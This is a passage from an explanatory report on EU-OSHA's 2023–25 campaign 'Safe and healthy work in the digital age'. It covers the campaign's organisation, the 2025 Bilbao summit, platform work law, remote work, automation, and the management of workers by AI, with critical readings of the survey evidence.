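# The EU-OSHA Healthy Workplaces Campaign 2023–25, "Safe and healthy work in the digital age"

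## How the campaign was organised, from launch to closing summit

The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) is the European Union's information agency for occupational safety and health (OSH), which means preventing physical and mental injury and illness caused by work. From October 2023 to December 2025 it ran a Europe-wide campaign called "Safe and healthy work in the digital age". The campaign was for employers, workers and policymakers, and covered the risks and benefits of digital technology for workers. Its topics included warehouse robots, home working and software that assigns shifts.

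### EU-OSHA and the Healthy Workplaces Campaigns

The EU set up EU-OSHA in 1994 and based it in Bilbao, in northern Spain, according to the agency's press release *Digital transformation and worker wellbeing take centre stage* (2025). Its founding regulation tasks it with supplying technical, scientific and economic information to EU institutions, member states and others in the field. It does not write rules or inspect workplaces. Governments, employers' associations and trade unions from the member states govern it together, an arrangement known as tripartism. EU institutions and European-level organisations of employers and workers also take part.

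EU-OSHA is a small agency, with 65 staff at the start of 2025 and a budget of €17.9 million for that year. In its work plan, the *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025), management names staff capacity as the main limit on what the agency can achieve. Since 2000 it has put much of its public effort into the Healthy Workplaces Campaign, which covers a single theme for two or three years. Earlier themes included stress, dangerous substances and musculoskeletal disorders (injuries and pain in muscles, joints and the back). EU-OSHA describes the series as the largest of its kind in the world. Planning starts early. The management board first discussed the theme for 2029 in December 2025.

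### The employer's existing duties

The main EU law on safety and health at work is the 1989 OSH Framework Directive (89/391/EEC). Under Article 6, employers must take the measures necessary to protect workers' safety and health, including preventing risks, informing and training staff, and providing the necessary organisation and means. Employers must also assess the risks in their workplaces and consult workers and their representatives. Each member state has transposed the directive, so these duties apply to employers through national law.

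The directive predates nearly all the technology in the campaign. EU-OSHA's campaign guide, *Safe and healthy work in the digital age* (2023), nonetheless places the risks of digitalisation within the directive's scope. It also lists narrower laws that apply, including the directives on display screens and working time and the General Data Protection Regulation. An employer who installs a shift-planning system therefore already has to assess how it will affect staff. The campaign could help with that assessment, but it could not create new duties or punish anyone for ignoring a duty.

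EU-OSHA considered the existing law incomplete. In its press briefing *Safe and healthy work in the digital age*, the agency attributed many of the risks to a lack of specific regulation and to technology that moves faster than the law. Most member states also apply OSH law only in part to the self-employed, who include most people who work through online platforms. Some of the missing rules arrived during the campaign. EU-OSHA's 2023 guide, which has the same title as the briefing, describes the AI Act and the directive on platform work as proposals, but both became law in 2024. The agency then counted spreading knowledge of them among the campaign's uses.

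### Objectives, priority areas and research

EU-OSHA gave the campaign five objectives:

1. Raise awareness of what the digital transformation of work means for safety and health, including the business case for prevention.
2. Increase practical knowledge of how to use digital technology safely and productively, in all sectors and among specific groups such as women and migrants.
3. Improve knowledge of new and emerging risks and opportunities.
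4. Promote risk assessment and active management of the change, through access to good practice, checklists and other tools.
5. Bring stakeholders together to exchange information and to collaborate.

Most of the five objectives concern what people know. Only the fourth comes close to addressing what employers do, and none has a numerical target or specifies a change in workplaces that the agency could later count.

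The campaign had five priority areas: work through digital platforms, the automation of tasks, remote and hybrid work, the management of workers through artificial intelligence (AI), and smart digital systems (devices such as wearable sensors that collect data to prevent harm). The material came mainly from a research programme on digitalisation that EU-OSHA ran from 2020 to 2023, with additions from its foresight studies and its work on how firms comply with OSH law. The agency deliberately bases each campaign on research already done, which reuses its reports and saves the campaign the cost of new ones.

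All five areas share a principle that EU-OSHA calls "human-in-command". Digital systems should support human decisions without replacing them, people should keep control, and employers should inform and consult workers about the systems they use. The Framework Directive already largely requires this consultation, but human control was more of an aspiration in 2023. The guide cites the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, which wanted the human-in-command principle written into all AI regulation.

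The campaign also focused heavily on psychosocial risks, which are risks to mental or physical health that come from how employers organise and manage work. Typical examples are excessive workload, isolation and a lack of say over one's own tasks. These risks matter in digital work because a scheduling program or a performance monitor can change all of them without any physical change to the workplace.

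EU-OSHA draws its figures from two surveys of its own. In the European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER), most recently carried out in 2019 and 2024, workplaces report how they manage safety and health. In OSH Pulse, which the agency carried out in 2022 and 2025, workers report their own experience. The results are easy to confuse. In ESENER 2024, 43% of workplaces reported time pressure as a risk, while in OSH Pulse 2025, 44% of workers reported severe time pressure or overload. The ESENER figure is a share of workplaces, so a shop with six employees counts as much as a factory with six thousand, whereas the OSH Pulse figure is a share of workers.

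### How a message reached a workplace

EU-OSHA states in its work plan that it "cannot reach workplaces directly", so it relies on intermediaries to pass on everything it produces. The campaign's material on platform work, for example, draws on a review of such work and its risks that Karolien Lenaerts and three co-authors completed for the agency in 2021. Staff in Bilbao condensed the review, and its definition of platform work and four types of platform fill a page of the campaign guide. Translators then put the guide into the 25 languages listed on EU-OSHA's *Campaign Guide* page: every official EU language except Irish, plus Icelandic and Norwegian.

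From there the material went to the focal points. A focal point is the national body, usually the lead OSH authority, that represents EU-OSHA in a country and coordinates the campaign there. It works with a national network that includes employers' and workers' representatives, which the agency describes as unique among EU agencies. Focal points and other partners adapt the material, because most of it is not meant for direct use on a shop floor and may need tailoring to a country or sector. They present it at a seminar or training day, and an employer, a safety officer or a works council member takes it back to the workplace. EU-OSHA says it has only indirect influence over the people on whom any change then depends.

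Translation can delay the process. The core products came out in most languages from the start, but for many other publications the agency offers focal points a portfolio of texts for translation. In its plan for 2026, the agency lists stronger multilingual work among the activities it will carry out only if it receives extra funding.

A separate scheme, the Focal Points' Assistance Tool (FAST), funds the local events. A focal point chooses a topic and an event format from a menu, and EU-OSHA supplies money, logistics and content. FAST operates in 30 countries and produces 150 to 200 events a year for specialised audiences such as employers' associations, unions and vocational teachers. These events cover all of the agency's work, not just the digital campaign. The scheme also pays for expert exchanges and for training for the focal points. Its weakness is that each country's programme reflects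 national priorities, so there is no guarantee that all five areas received attention everywhere.

Joaquín Pérez Rey, Spain's secretary of state for employment, said the country had contributed more than 60 activities, according to *Healthy Workplaces Summit 2025* (2025), EU-OSHA's summary of the closing event. The Basque regional government joined the campaign early through its own OSH institute. Austria is a clearer example of how a country could adapt the campaign. Its Central Labour Inspectorate presented a "Digitalisation Risk Matrix", which sets the campaign's priority areas against types of psychosocial risk. The matrix leads the user towards concrete steps, which makes it more useful to an employer than a general appeal to put people first. Geronimo Grieger, an occupational psychologist at the inspectorate, demonstrated it using the example of a logistics firm where digital tracking,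 introduced for efficiency, could make workers compete with one another and cause stress.

### The partner networks

Focal points carried the national work, and several other networks worked alongside them.

| Network | Who belongs to it | Role in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| National focal points | Usually the lead OSH authority, with a network of employers and workers | Coordinate the campaign in their country, organise events, collect award entries |
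| European social partners | Organisations of employers and workers, such as BusinessEurope and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Represent both sides of industry at European level and back the campaign |
| Official campaign partners | About 100 international or pan-European companies and organisations | Spread the campaign's messages and support it in practical ways |
| Media partners | Journalists and editors with an interest in OSH | Publicise the campaign |
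| Enterprise Europe Network | A support network for small and medium-sized firms, with OSH ambassadors in over 20 countries | Promote the campaign among smaller businesses |
| OSHVET | Ambassadors in vocational education and training | Bring the subject to training centres |
| EU institutions | In particular the governments that hold the Council presidency | Give political support |

In return, official partners received publicity on the campaign website and places at networking and good practice events. They also organised one of the summit's sessions, where safety managers from the seatbelt and airbag maker ZF Lifetec and the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim described how they use or govern digital tools.

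This kind of partnership was open only to organisations with a presence in several member states, which excluded small firms with one site. Yet small and medium-sized firms make up over 90% of EU enterprises, and EU-OSHA regards them as the least able to foresee how digital tools will affect their workers. The campaign relied on focal points, the Enterprise Europe Network and any trade associations they belonged to in order to reach them.

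### Materials and timetable

The guide was the central document. EU-OSHA also produced a poster, a leaflet, a slide presentation and a video. It published research reports, policy briefs, info sheets, case studies of companies, and articles in OSHwiki, its online encyclopaedia, to which outside experts also contribute. Virtual information sessions covered each priority area. A toolkit explained how to run a local campaign, and vocational teachers had separate resources. Most of the material was available in 25 languages. "Napo in… robots at work", one of a series of short animated films about a character who gets into trouble with workplace hazards, needed little translation because Napo never speaks.

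The campaign partners were due to meet in September 2023. The European Commission, the Spanish presidency of the EU Council and EU-OSHA launched the campaign together on 25 October, as Make Difference Media's *Future of work* (2023) reported. The campaign website and the competition for the Good Practice Awards opened the same month. Local activities ran throughout 2024 and 2025 and clustered around the European Week for Safety and Health at Work, which is held at the end of every October and includes conferences, competitions, training sessions and film screenings. EU-OSHA scheduled a good practice exchange with its official partners for spring 2025 and the announcement of the award winners for April. The closing summit took place in December 2025, a month later than planned in the guide.

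### The Bilbao summit and the question of binding law

More than 400 OSH professionals, policymakers, social partners and focal points came to the Euskalduna Conference Centre in Bilbao on 3 and 4 December 2025. The programme had two plenary sessions and six parallel ones. Researchers and practitioners discussed how digital tools reorganise work and affect mental health, and how workers can take part in introducing them. Other sessions covered the use of technology for prevention, the role safety experts should play in designing it, and law and ethics.

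Speakers repeatedly discussed what the law should require, although the campaign itself had no power to impose rules. Giulio Romani, confederal secretary of the ETUC, made the most specific demand, calling for a binding EU directive on psychosocial risks that would protect all workers and set consistent standards across member states. He said that current European policy only partly meets the ETUC's wishes.

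Kris De Meester, chair of the health and safety group at the employers' confederation BusinessEurope, was on the same panel. He called mental health a workplace priority but said there was "no absolute one employer view" because companies are at different levels of maturity. He spoke of a balance between what employers can offer and what workers can bring, and of dialogue, trust and respect. EU-OSHA's summary does not record him supporting or rejecting a directive.

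Employers already have a legal duty to prevent psychosocial risks, so the dispute is over whether a general duty is enough. Employers clearly fall short of it, as only 39% of enterprises in ESENER 2024 reported an action plan against work-related stress. A union can take that figure as proof that the general duty is too vague to enforce. But enterprises also report that these risks are hard to address, that people are reluctant to talk about them, and that expertise or money is lacking. A directive alone would not solve any of these problems. The 39% figure doesn't show which explanation matters more, and comparing countries with and without detailed national rules would be a better test.

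Pérez Rey warned that the EU's discussions about regulatory "simplification" must not weaken the protection of workers, and Romani likewise insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation". Pérez Rey also wanted renewed efforts on the right to disconnect from work and on the transparency of algorithms. He said Spain plans to update its 30-year-old law on occupational risks to take account of digitalisation.

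EU-OSHA uses the word for OiRA, its free online tool that helps small firms carry out a risk assessment. OiRA makes it easier to comply but doesn't change the duty. The Spanish government and the unions were worried about the word's other meaning, a reduction of the duty itself.

Two members of the European Parliament gave video addresses supporting legislation. Li Andersson, chair of the employment committee, asked for forward-looking rules on AI and algorithms that manage workers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, was more concerned with enforcing existing laws: "Without enforcement, we are talking only about paperwork." Maria Luisa Cabral, speaking for the Commission, pointed to newly opened consultations on a future Quality Jobs Act. None of these speakers could commit the EU to anything in Bilbao, and the summit ended without a common position on new law.

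### The successor campaign on mental health

EU-OSHA used the summit to introduce its next campaign, "Together for mental health at work". The new campaign began on schedule on 13 October 2026 (EU-OSHA, *Launch of the Healthy Workplaces Campaign 2026-28*, 2026) and will run until 2028. The digital campaign was already linked to mental health, because the Commission had listed it among the flagship initiatives of its 2023 policy on the subject.

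The five priority areas this time are the assessment and management of psychosocial risks; violence and harassment, including sexual harassment; the links between physical risks and mental health; the health and social care sector; and support for mental health at work. Digital work has no priority area of its own, but technology appears as a source of risk. In its new guide, *Together for mental health at work* (2026), EU-OSHA writes that digitalisation has made psychosocial risks more widespread, and names isolation and blurred boundaries between work and home as dangers of remote and hybrid work.

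The new guide also states more firmly that employers should first try to remove a risk, then take organisational and technical measures, and only then help individuals. In practice, employers tend to do the reverse. In OSH Pulse 2025, 53% of workers said their workplace offered awareness raising and information on training and stress, while 35% reported measures such as changes to how work is organised. Under the guide, an employer whose scheduling software overloads staff would change the schedules before offering resilience training.

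## Platform work, remote work and the automation of tasks

Digital technology can change whom people work for, where they work and which parts of a job they still do themselves. Three of the campaign's five priority areas deal with these changes, and in each the employer's duty to prevent harm is difficult to apply for a different reason. A food courier may not legally have an employer. An office worker at home has one, but the employer rarely sees the workplace. On an automated building site, the employer can see the machine, but the new risks it brings are hard to notice.

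### Platform work

EU-OSHA defines digital platform work as "all paid work provided through, on or mediated by an online platform". This covers both a full-time meal courier and an accountant who finds one client a year through a website. More than 500 platforms operate in the EU, and most sell services performed in person. Estimates of the workforce's size vary widely. The campaign guide cites survey estimates that between 9.5% and 11% of workers have earned money through a platform. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number at about 43 million people, which would be around a fifth of the EU's workforce.

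Because the definition is so wide, EU-OSHA sorts platform work by three characteristics: whether people do it online or on location, how much skill it takes, and how much control the platform has over it. The guide's four example occupations fit in roughly like this:

| Worker | Where the work takes place | Skill | Typical control by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food courier | On location | Lower | High |
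| Handyman | On location | Higher | Lower |
| Content moderator | Online | Lower | High |
| Programmer | Online | Higher | Lower |

Location and skill depend largely on the occupation, but control depends on the company. One delivery app may fix the price, route and deadline while another lets couriers pick their orders, so two couriers in the same city can fall into different categories. Skilled workers can also be closely controlled, although the examples suggest otherwise. Nurses now find shifts through platforms, and a nurse whose app assigns and rates every shift is closely controlled.

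Most of the hazards of platform work, such as traffic accidents for couriers, also exist when the same job is done outside a platform. Platforms add risks through the way they organise the work: long hours, a faster pace, digital surveillance and isolation from colleagues. Software that assigns and rates the work can also put pressure on workers to accept dangerous jobs. Simet and Bacciarelli report that, in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers described taking trips they considered dangerous because refusing could lower their ratings and even lead to the loss of their accounts. These reports come from the drivers themselves, so they show how the pressure works but not how many accidents it causes.

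The legal problem comes from employment status. Platforms usually class the people who work through them as self-employed, and a self-employed courier has no employer to assess the risks, provide a helmet or pay for training. Because most member states apply OSH law only in part to the self-employed, a restaurant's own delivery driver can have full protection on a route where a platform courier has very little. Employee status depends mainly on subordination, meaning how far one person works under another's direction. Platform control matters so much in the typology because it affects both the risk and the right to protection from it.

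The campaign gave less detailed advice on platform work than on home working. EU-OSHA aimed its material at platforms, their workers and policymakers, and offered practical tools separately, but the guide doesn't list measures that a platform should take. At the Bilbao summit, Alessio Bertolini of Fairwork, a University of Oxford project on working conditions in the platform economy, presented EU-OSHA policy briefs on three ways to improve platform work: voluntary initiatives such as Fairwork itself, platforms run as cooperatives, and regulation, which is the only one of the three that can compel an unwilling company to change.

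#### Spain's riders' law

The guide's example is Spain's riders' law, which came into force in 2021. It created a legal presumption that people who deliver goods through platforms are employees. It also required every type of digital platform to inform workers' legal representatives about algorithms that may affect working conditions or access to employment. EU-OSHA chose the law because unclear employment status and opaque algorithms are among the causes of platform work's risks that research identifies most often.

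The presumption applies only to the delivery sector, so it would help the courier in the table but not the handyman, the moderator or the programmer. The duty to explain algorithms covers all platforms, but the information goes to workers' representatives, which a scattered workforce may not have. Enforcement has also been slow. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery app Glovo were employees, but in December 2026 the authorities were still seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

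#### The Platform Work Directive in December 2026

The EU has since adopted similar rules for all sectors. Directive (EU) 2024/2831 dates from October 2024, according to *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a summary by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. Where a platform controls the work, the law must presume an employment relationship, and the company has to prove otherwise. People also gain rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

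The presumption's effect will depend on each country. Earlier drafts listed concrete signs of control, but the final text leaves member states to define when a platform counts as an employer, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's plans. A government could set criteria so strict that few couriers meet them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a tally by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans.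 Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December. Spain also missed the deadline, although the campaign had presented its law as an example.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a courier generally can't rely on it against a private company until it becomes national law. Some countries will not be very late. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to apply from January 2027. The EU's Court of Justice can fine slower countries, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. Unions also warn that some governments plan to use the implementation to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement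 law protecting delivery*.

Even a law passed on time may not protect the workers it is meant for. In German food delivery, many couriers work for subcontractors, so they may formally be employees, but not of the platform that organises their work. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal from the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, to make platforms employ couriers directly. The Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status. The presumption of employment does not change the status of those who are genuinely self-employed, such as programmers who run one-person businesses, and they remain largely outside OSH law in most of the EU.

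### Remote and hybrid work

The law is simpler for home workers, since most of them are plainly employees. EU-OSHA defines remote work as any arrangement in which people use digital technology to work away from the employer's premises for most or part of their working time. Hybrid work combines this with time on the premises, so every hybrid worker is also a remote worker. Telework is a common name for remote work done at home, so a consultant who works from trains and hotels is a remote worker but not a teleworker. Other bodies define the terms differently. Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, counts full-time, hybrid and occasional arrangements all as telework, so its figures and EU-OSHA's describe different groups.

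Remote work removes some risks by changing where people work. People who work from home avoid commuting accidents, and those who control a process from a distance are not exposed to its fumes or machinery. The change of location also creates risks. A kitchen table is rarely the right height for eight hours of typing, colleagues are not there to notice that someone is struggling, and the working day has no clear end.

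#### What the 2022 survey can and cannot tell

In OSH Pulse 2022, 17% of workers had worked from home for most of the previous 12 months. These home-based workers were more likely than workers as a whole to report social isolation (56.8%), severe time pressure or overload (46.9%) and an increased workload (33.2%), and to say that digital technology set the speed or pace of their work (61.2%). They were less likely to report violence or verbal abuse from customers, patients or pupils (7.9%, against 15.7% of all workers), harassment or bullying (4.4%, against 7.3%), or a lack of autonomy or influence over their work (14.4%).

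The survey can't establish that working from home isolates people or protects them from abuse, because people who work from home have different jobs from people who don't. Nurses, bus drivers and shop assistants meet angry members of the public and cannot work from home. Accountants meet few of them in the office or at home, so sending accountants home would barely change their risk, yet the figures would still show a large gap in exposure to abuse between home workers and everyone else. EU-OSHA acknowledges this for violence, noting that home-based workers mostly have jobs with less contact with third parties.

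The same caution applies to the negative findings. Software is more likely to set the pace of screen work, whether at home or in an office, so part of the 61.2% probably reflects the type of work rather than its location. A direct effect of home working on isolation is more plausible, because it separates people from their colleagues. But many countries still had pandemic restrictions during the 12 months before the survey, and these also isolated people. A better test would compare people doing the same job at home and in the office, or follow the same people as they switch between the two.

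"All workers" includes the home workers themselves, which narrows the gap slightly. If they are the 17% mentioned above, the rate of violence or abuse among everyone else is about 17.3%, not 15.7%. The results on pace and autonomy are compatible, since a support agent may choose when to start work but then have to keep up with a queue of tickets.

Newer data are similarly mixed. The Eurofound report *Working anytime, anywhere* (Blanco Ameneiros et al., 2026) found that telework is associated with a better work–life balance and less burnout and exhaustion. But remote workers were more likely than people on the employer's premises to work long hours, work in their free time and feel a need to be constantly available. Workers with a say over their schedules did well, while highly flexible schedules without that say were worse for health than fixed ones.

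#### Risk assessment at home and the right to disconnect

Employers must assess the risks of remote work, but they can't inspect a home as they would a factory. The campaign therefore advised them to involve workers in the assessment, and supplied a checklist and the online tool OiRA to help. It also recommended training for supervisors of remote workers and a written policy on remote work that covers risk assessment, ergonomic equipment, hours of availability and expected results. Workers can use a checklist to assess a desk or chair, but isolation and overload are harder to record that way, and workers may not want to admit to them. Regular contact with a trained supervisor probably helps more with these problems than a checklist does.

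The guide's example is Merck Serono, a pharmaceutical company with 900 employees in Italy. The company considered home working during the pandemic a success, and at the end of 2020 it negotiated an agreement with trade unions to make home working a normal arrangement for every job that allows it. Participation is voluntary, the company provides laptops and other IT equipment, and each employee settles the details with the head of the unit. Working hours are negotiated at each site. EU-OSHA says the agreement boosts productivity and well-being but gives no figures for either. The agreement is useful as a model of procedure because the unions helped design the scheme and also help run it.

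The right to disconnect is the right not to answer work calls and messages outside working hours. Blanco Ameneiros found that frequent contact outside working hours was among the aspects of working time with the strongest negative effect on stress, mental strain and work–life balance. Thirteen countries had national provisions on the right in 2025, most of them introduced since the pandemic. Eight years after France legislated, its employees were among the least likely in the EU to be contacted after hours. This is consistent with such laws working, but a ranking of countries can't separate the law's effect from that of French habits that may have existed before it.

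The EU has no general right to disconnect. Existing rules on working time and health give some protection, and the Commission has consulted employers and unions on adding more (European Commission, *Future of Work in Europe*). The results will feed into its planned Quality Jobs Act (Angene, 2026, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*). The Commission has also considered revising the directive on display screens (EPRS, 2026, *Psychosocial risks at work*, European Parliament research briefing). At the end of November 2026, the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for the Act in early December (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026, *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*). Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to it.

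### The automation of tasks

EU-OSHA uses "automation" to mean any device or system that partly or fully carries out a function that a human did or could conceivably do. The campaign focused on AI-based software and advanced robots, including "cobots", which work closely with people. In the OSH Pulse survey of 2022, before the campaign began, only 3% of workers used robots that interact with them.

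The campaign analysed tasks because machines usually take over only some of the functions in a job, and the risk changes with the function. EU-OSHA separates cognitive tasks, which involve processing information, from physical tasks, which involve acting on objects. Some systems do both. The Greek cement company Titan, one of the guide's cases, develops sorting machines in which AI scans a product to check whether it meets the criteria and a robotic component removes it if it doesn't. A scanning fault produces a wrong decision, while the moving part can injure someone if it malfunctions. An assessment of the sorter's job as a whole could easily miss one of these risks.

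EU-OSHA's case study of AI-controlled excavators describes a system that automates trenching, which is dangerous because trench walls can collapse, heavy machinery moves close to people, and operators spend long days in a vibrating cab. Sascha Wischniewski, an ergonomics specialist at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, discussed it at the Bilbao summit together with a case on robots that inspect oil and gas installations. Both cases illustrated how advanced robotics can reduce people's exposure to dangerous tasks. According to EU-OSHA's summary of the event, they also required more mental effort from workers and made them worry about losing their jobs.

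The other risks in the campaign guide follow from the operator's new role. Digging requires constant attention to the ground, but supervising a machine that digs well leaves the operator with little to do for hours. The operator may stop checking the machine (over-reliance) or lose track of what is going on around it (loss of situation awareness). Skills also fade, so if the system stops at an unexpected pipe, the operator must take over at the hardest moment, possibly after weeks without practice. Operators may also wonder how long the company will need them. Keeping people away from a collapsing trench is still a benefit, but an employer who considers only the danger removed will overestimate how much the machine improves safety and health.

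Wischniewski advised involving workers early, communicating clearly during the change, following established principles for designing human-machine interaction, and considering safety from the start. EU-OSHA also recommends retraining workers without letting their old skills lapse, and insists that they stay in control of the whole process. For the excavator, that could mean having operators dig manually on a regular basis and telling them honestly how automation will affect jobs.

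Titan's assessment was narrower. The company recognised that self-learning AI can be unpredictable, so it set firm boundaries for the machines and trained its clients to use them. It found no additional risks that called for specific guidance, because the AI acts only inside the machine. That reasoning works for collisions, but it doesn't cover workers who fear for their jobs or have to keep up with a machine that sorts much faster than they do. The guide doesn't mention this gap.

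Analysing work task by task can miss how automation changes the whole job. EU-OSHA expects machines to take the risky and repetitive tasks and leave people the safe and creative ones, but employers automate what is technically feasible and profitable, so workers may be left with awkward cases, clearing jams or hours of supervision. Easy tasks also give people a rest between hard ones, so automating them can make the day more exhausting, even when each change is sensible on its own. Workers also fear losing their whole job rather than a single task. Employers need to look at each task first and then at the whole job again.

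### A content moderator working from home

A self-employed content moderator who reviews posts for a platform from home is doing both online platform work and remote work. If software filters out the obvious cases first, the work is also partly automated. If software assigns the remaining cases and times each decision, the work also falls under the management of workers through AI.

Platform work raises the question of the moderator's employment status, remote work draws attention to the workstation and isolation, and automation explains why only the difficult posts reach a human. Combining the three creates further problems. Nearly all the advice on remote work is addressed to an employer, who should assess the home, supply the chair and set the hours of availability. If the moderator is truly self-employed, nobody has that role. The automated filter may also make the work harder, because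 the posts it can't settle may be the most ambiguous or the most disturbing.

Moderators may spend their days looking at violence and abuse, but none of the five priority areas concerns what a person has to look at. The survey question on violence is about customers, patients and pupils, so a moderator who watches assaults all day could truthfully answer no. Counselling, limits on exposure and breaks after the worst material would matter more to this person than a better chair, but an assessment would identify these measures only if it started from the moderator's daily work.

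## Managing workers with AI and monitoring their safety with sensors

The campaign's fourth priority area covers software that does part of a supervisor's job in any workplace, such as assigning posts to a moderator for review and timing each decision. The fifth covers sensors and other devices meant to keep workers safe. Both kinds of technology collect data on people at work, and an employer can use the same data to manage workers or to monitor their safety.

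### From data to a shift plan

In AI-based worker management, an AI system uses data on workers and their work to make or support decisions about those workers. EU-OSHA describes the process in four steps, which a hypothetical supermarket can illustrate.

First, the tills collect data on when each cashier signs in, how many items they scan per minute and how much the shop sells each hour. Software then processes these records into a table showing each cashier's average speed and the shop's average sales for each hour of the week. Next, an AI model uses the table to predict a rush next Saturday from eleven to two, and recommends the six fastest cashiers for those hours. Finally, someone acts on the recommendation and the shift plan goes out to the cashiers' phones.

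The decision is semi-automated if the store manager receives the plan as a draft and can change it, and fully automated if the software sends it out without human supervision. The difference can be small in practice, because a busy manager may approve every draft without reading it.

Such a system saves time and can make scheduling more flexible for staff. But it may also assign the fastest cashier to every Saturday rush without giving them a say. Some employers also monitor their workers. EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence for worker management* describes how the British bank Barclays used software in some offices to track time at desks and the length of toilet breaks, and to tell workers when a break was too long.

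### Fixed rules and trained models

EU-OSHA's campaign guide distinguishes AI-based worker management from algorithmic management, which it calls "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. AI, by contrast, can deal with uncertainty and respond to changes in its environment.

The guide's distinction between algorithmic management and management with AI is weak. Suppose the supermarket replaces its model with one written rule, that the six fastest cashiers work the busiest hours. The fastest cashier still has the same exhausting Saturdays. By the guide's definition this is algorithmic management, and the same table will always produce the same plan. But a trained model can behave the same way. Once training has set its weights, the numbers that determine its output, the same table gives the same plan unless the developer has built in an element of chance. The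 written rule also responds to change, since new sales figures lead to a new plan.

Where the rule comes from matters more. A person wrote the supermarket's rule, so a union representative can read it and argue against it. A model derives its rule from past data and may pick up patterns that nobody intended, such as giving fewer hours to people who were once off sick, and these errors are harder to find. The AI Act also treats the two kinds of system differently.

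EU-OSHA did not keep to the distinction. Its campaign info sheet on the subject refers to "algorithmic or artificial intelligence (AI) systems" together. Many researchers use "algorithmic management" for both, and the studies below generally do too.

### How many workers are managed by software

The polling company Ipsos interviewed 25,688 workers in the EU by telephone in March and April 2025 for the OSH Pulse survey. *OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025) reports the answers for all workers, and an EU-OSHA infographic adds those of platform workers.

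| What the organisation uses digital technologies for | All workers | Platform workers |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating tasks, working time or shifts automatically | 27% | 31% |
| Having customers, colleagues or others rate performance | 26% | 30% |
| Giving automated instructions | 26% | 30% |
| Supervising or monitoring the worker | 25% | 28% |

The gap between the two groups is surprisingly small. Digital management has spread well beyond platforms, but the platform group also includes people who earn only part of their income from platform work, and some of them may have answered about another job.

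These figures don't show how many people AI systems manage. The infographic uses the word "algorithms", but the interviewers asked about "digital technologies". A supervisor who reads login times off a screen is monitoring staff digitally without any algorithm. The survey could also miss some cases, because interviewers asked workers what they knew about their organisation, and workers may not know that software ranks them. The share reporting automatic allocation fell from 30% in 2022 to 27%, but the question's wording also changed, so this is weak evidence of a real decline. Differences between countries are much larger, from 11% in Czechia to 37% in the Netherlands.

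The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed more than 70,000 workers in all member states in 2024 and 2025. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that 37% said their employer tracks their working hours, and that algorithmic management affected about a quarter. According to EU-OSHA, Ignacio González of the JRC told the Bilbao summit that around 60% of workers experience digital monitoring or algorithmic management to some degree. Much of this is time tracking, which can also protect workers against unpaid overtime.

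Estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Digital technologies for worker management* (Pesole and Cetrulo, 2024) cites a figure of 78% from OSH Pulse 2022, which includes anyone whose pace of work depends on digital technology. It also cites a narrower JRC survey from the same year, in which about one in five workers in Germany and one in three in Spain experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. "One in four" is therefore a reasonable figure for each separate use in the table, but not for AI-based worker management as a whole.

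### Effects on health

In OSH Pulse 2025, 48% of workers said digital technology sets the speed or pace of their work, 30% that it leaves them working in isolation and 28% that it increases their workload. These answers cover all digital technology at work, including email and laptops, so they are weak evidence about management software.

ALMA-AI, a project by eight national OSH institutes, studied algorithmic management more directly. Elsbeth de Korte of the Dutch research organisation TNO presented it in Bilbao. According to EU-OSHA's summary, each increase in the intensity of algorithmic management raises OSH problems by over 16.5%, but strong worker participation, transparency and practices that increase workers' autonomy can halve the negative effect on stress and workload.

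Both numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. For the project's report, *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 publications and did no statistical analysis of their own. The 16.5% comes from Annarosa Pesole's 2023 analysis of OSH Pulse 2022, which covered 27,250 workers. Each worker answered the survey once, so the analysis shows that algorithmic management and health problems occur together, but not why. The software may cause the problems, but hectic workplaces such as warehouses may also be more likely to buy it.

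The claim about halving is weaker still, because the summary doesn't identify the study or the comparison behind it. An earlier paper, *Management technologies and psychosocial risks* (Urzí Brancati and Curtarelli, 2021), also suggests otherwise. It found that measures such as an action plan against stress lowered psychosocial risks in general, but did not weaken the link between those risks and management technologies. The two findings could both be true, since a stress plan may help staff without changing the software, whereas workers who help design the software can change it.

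### An Italian and a Belgian automotive company

Pesole and Cetrulo's study, which EU-OSHA commissioned, provides the campaign's most detailed evidence on participation. It compares a car manufacturer in Belgium, with about 7,000 workers, and a supplier near Naples whose 49 employees coat synchroniser rings, a gearbox part. In both companies, software allocates tasks, monitors output and checks quality. The researchers visited the plants and interviewed 17 people in Belgium and 13 in Italy, without supervisors present.

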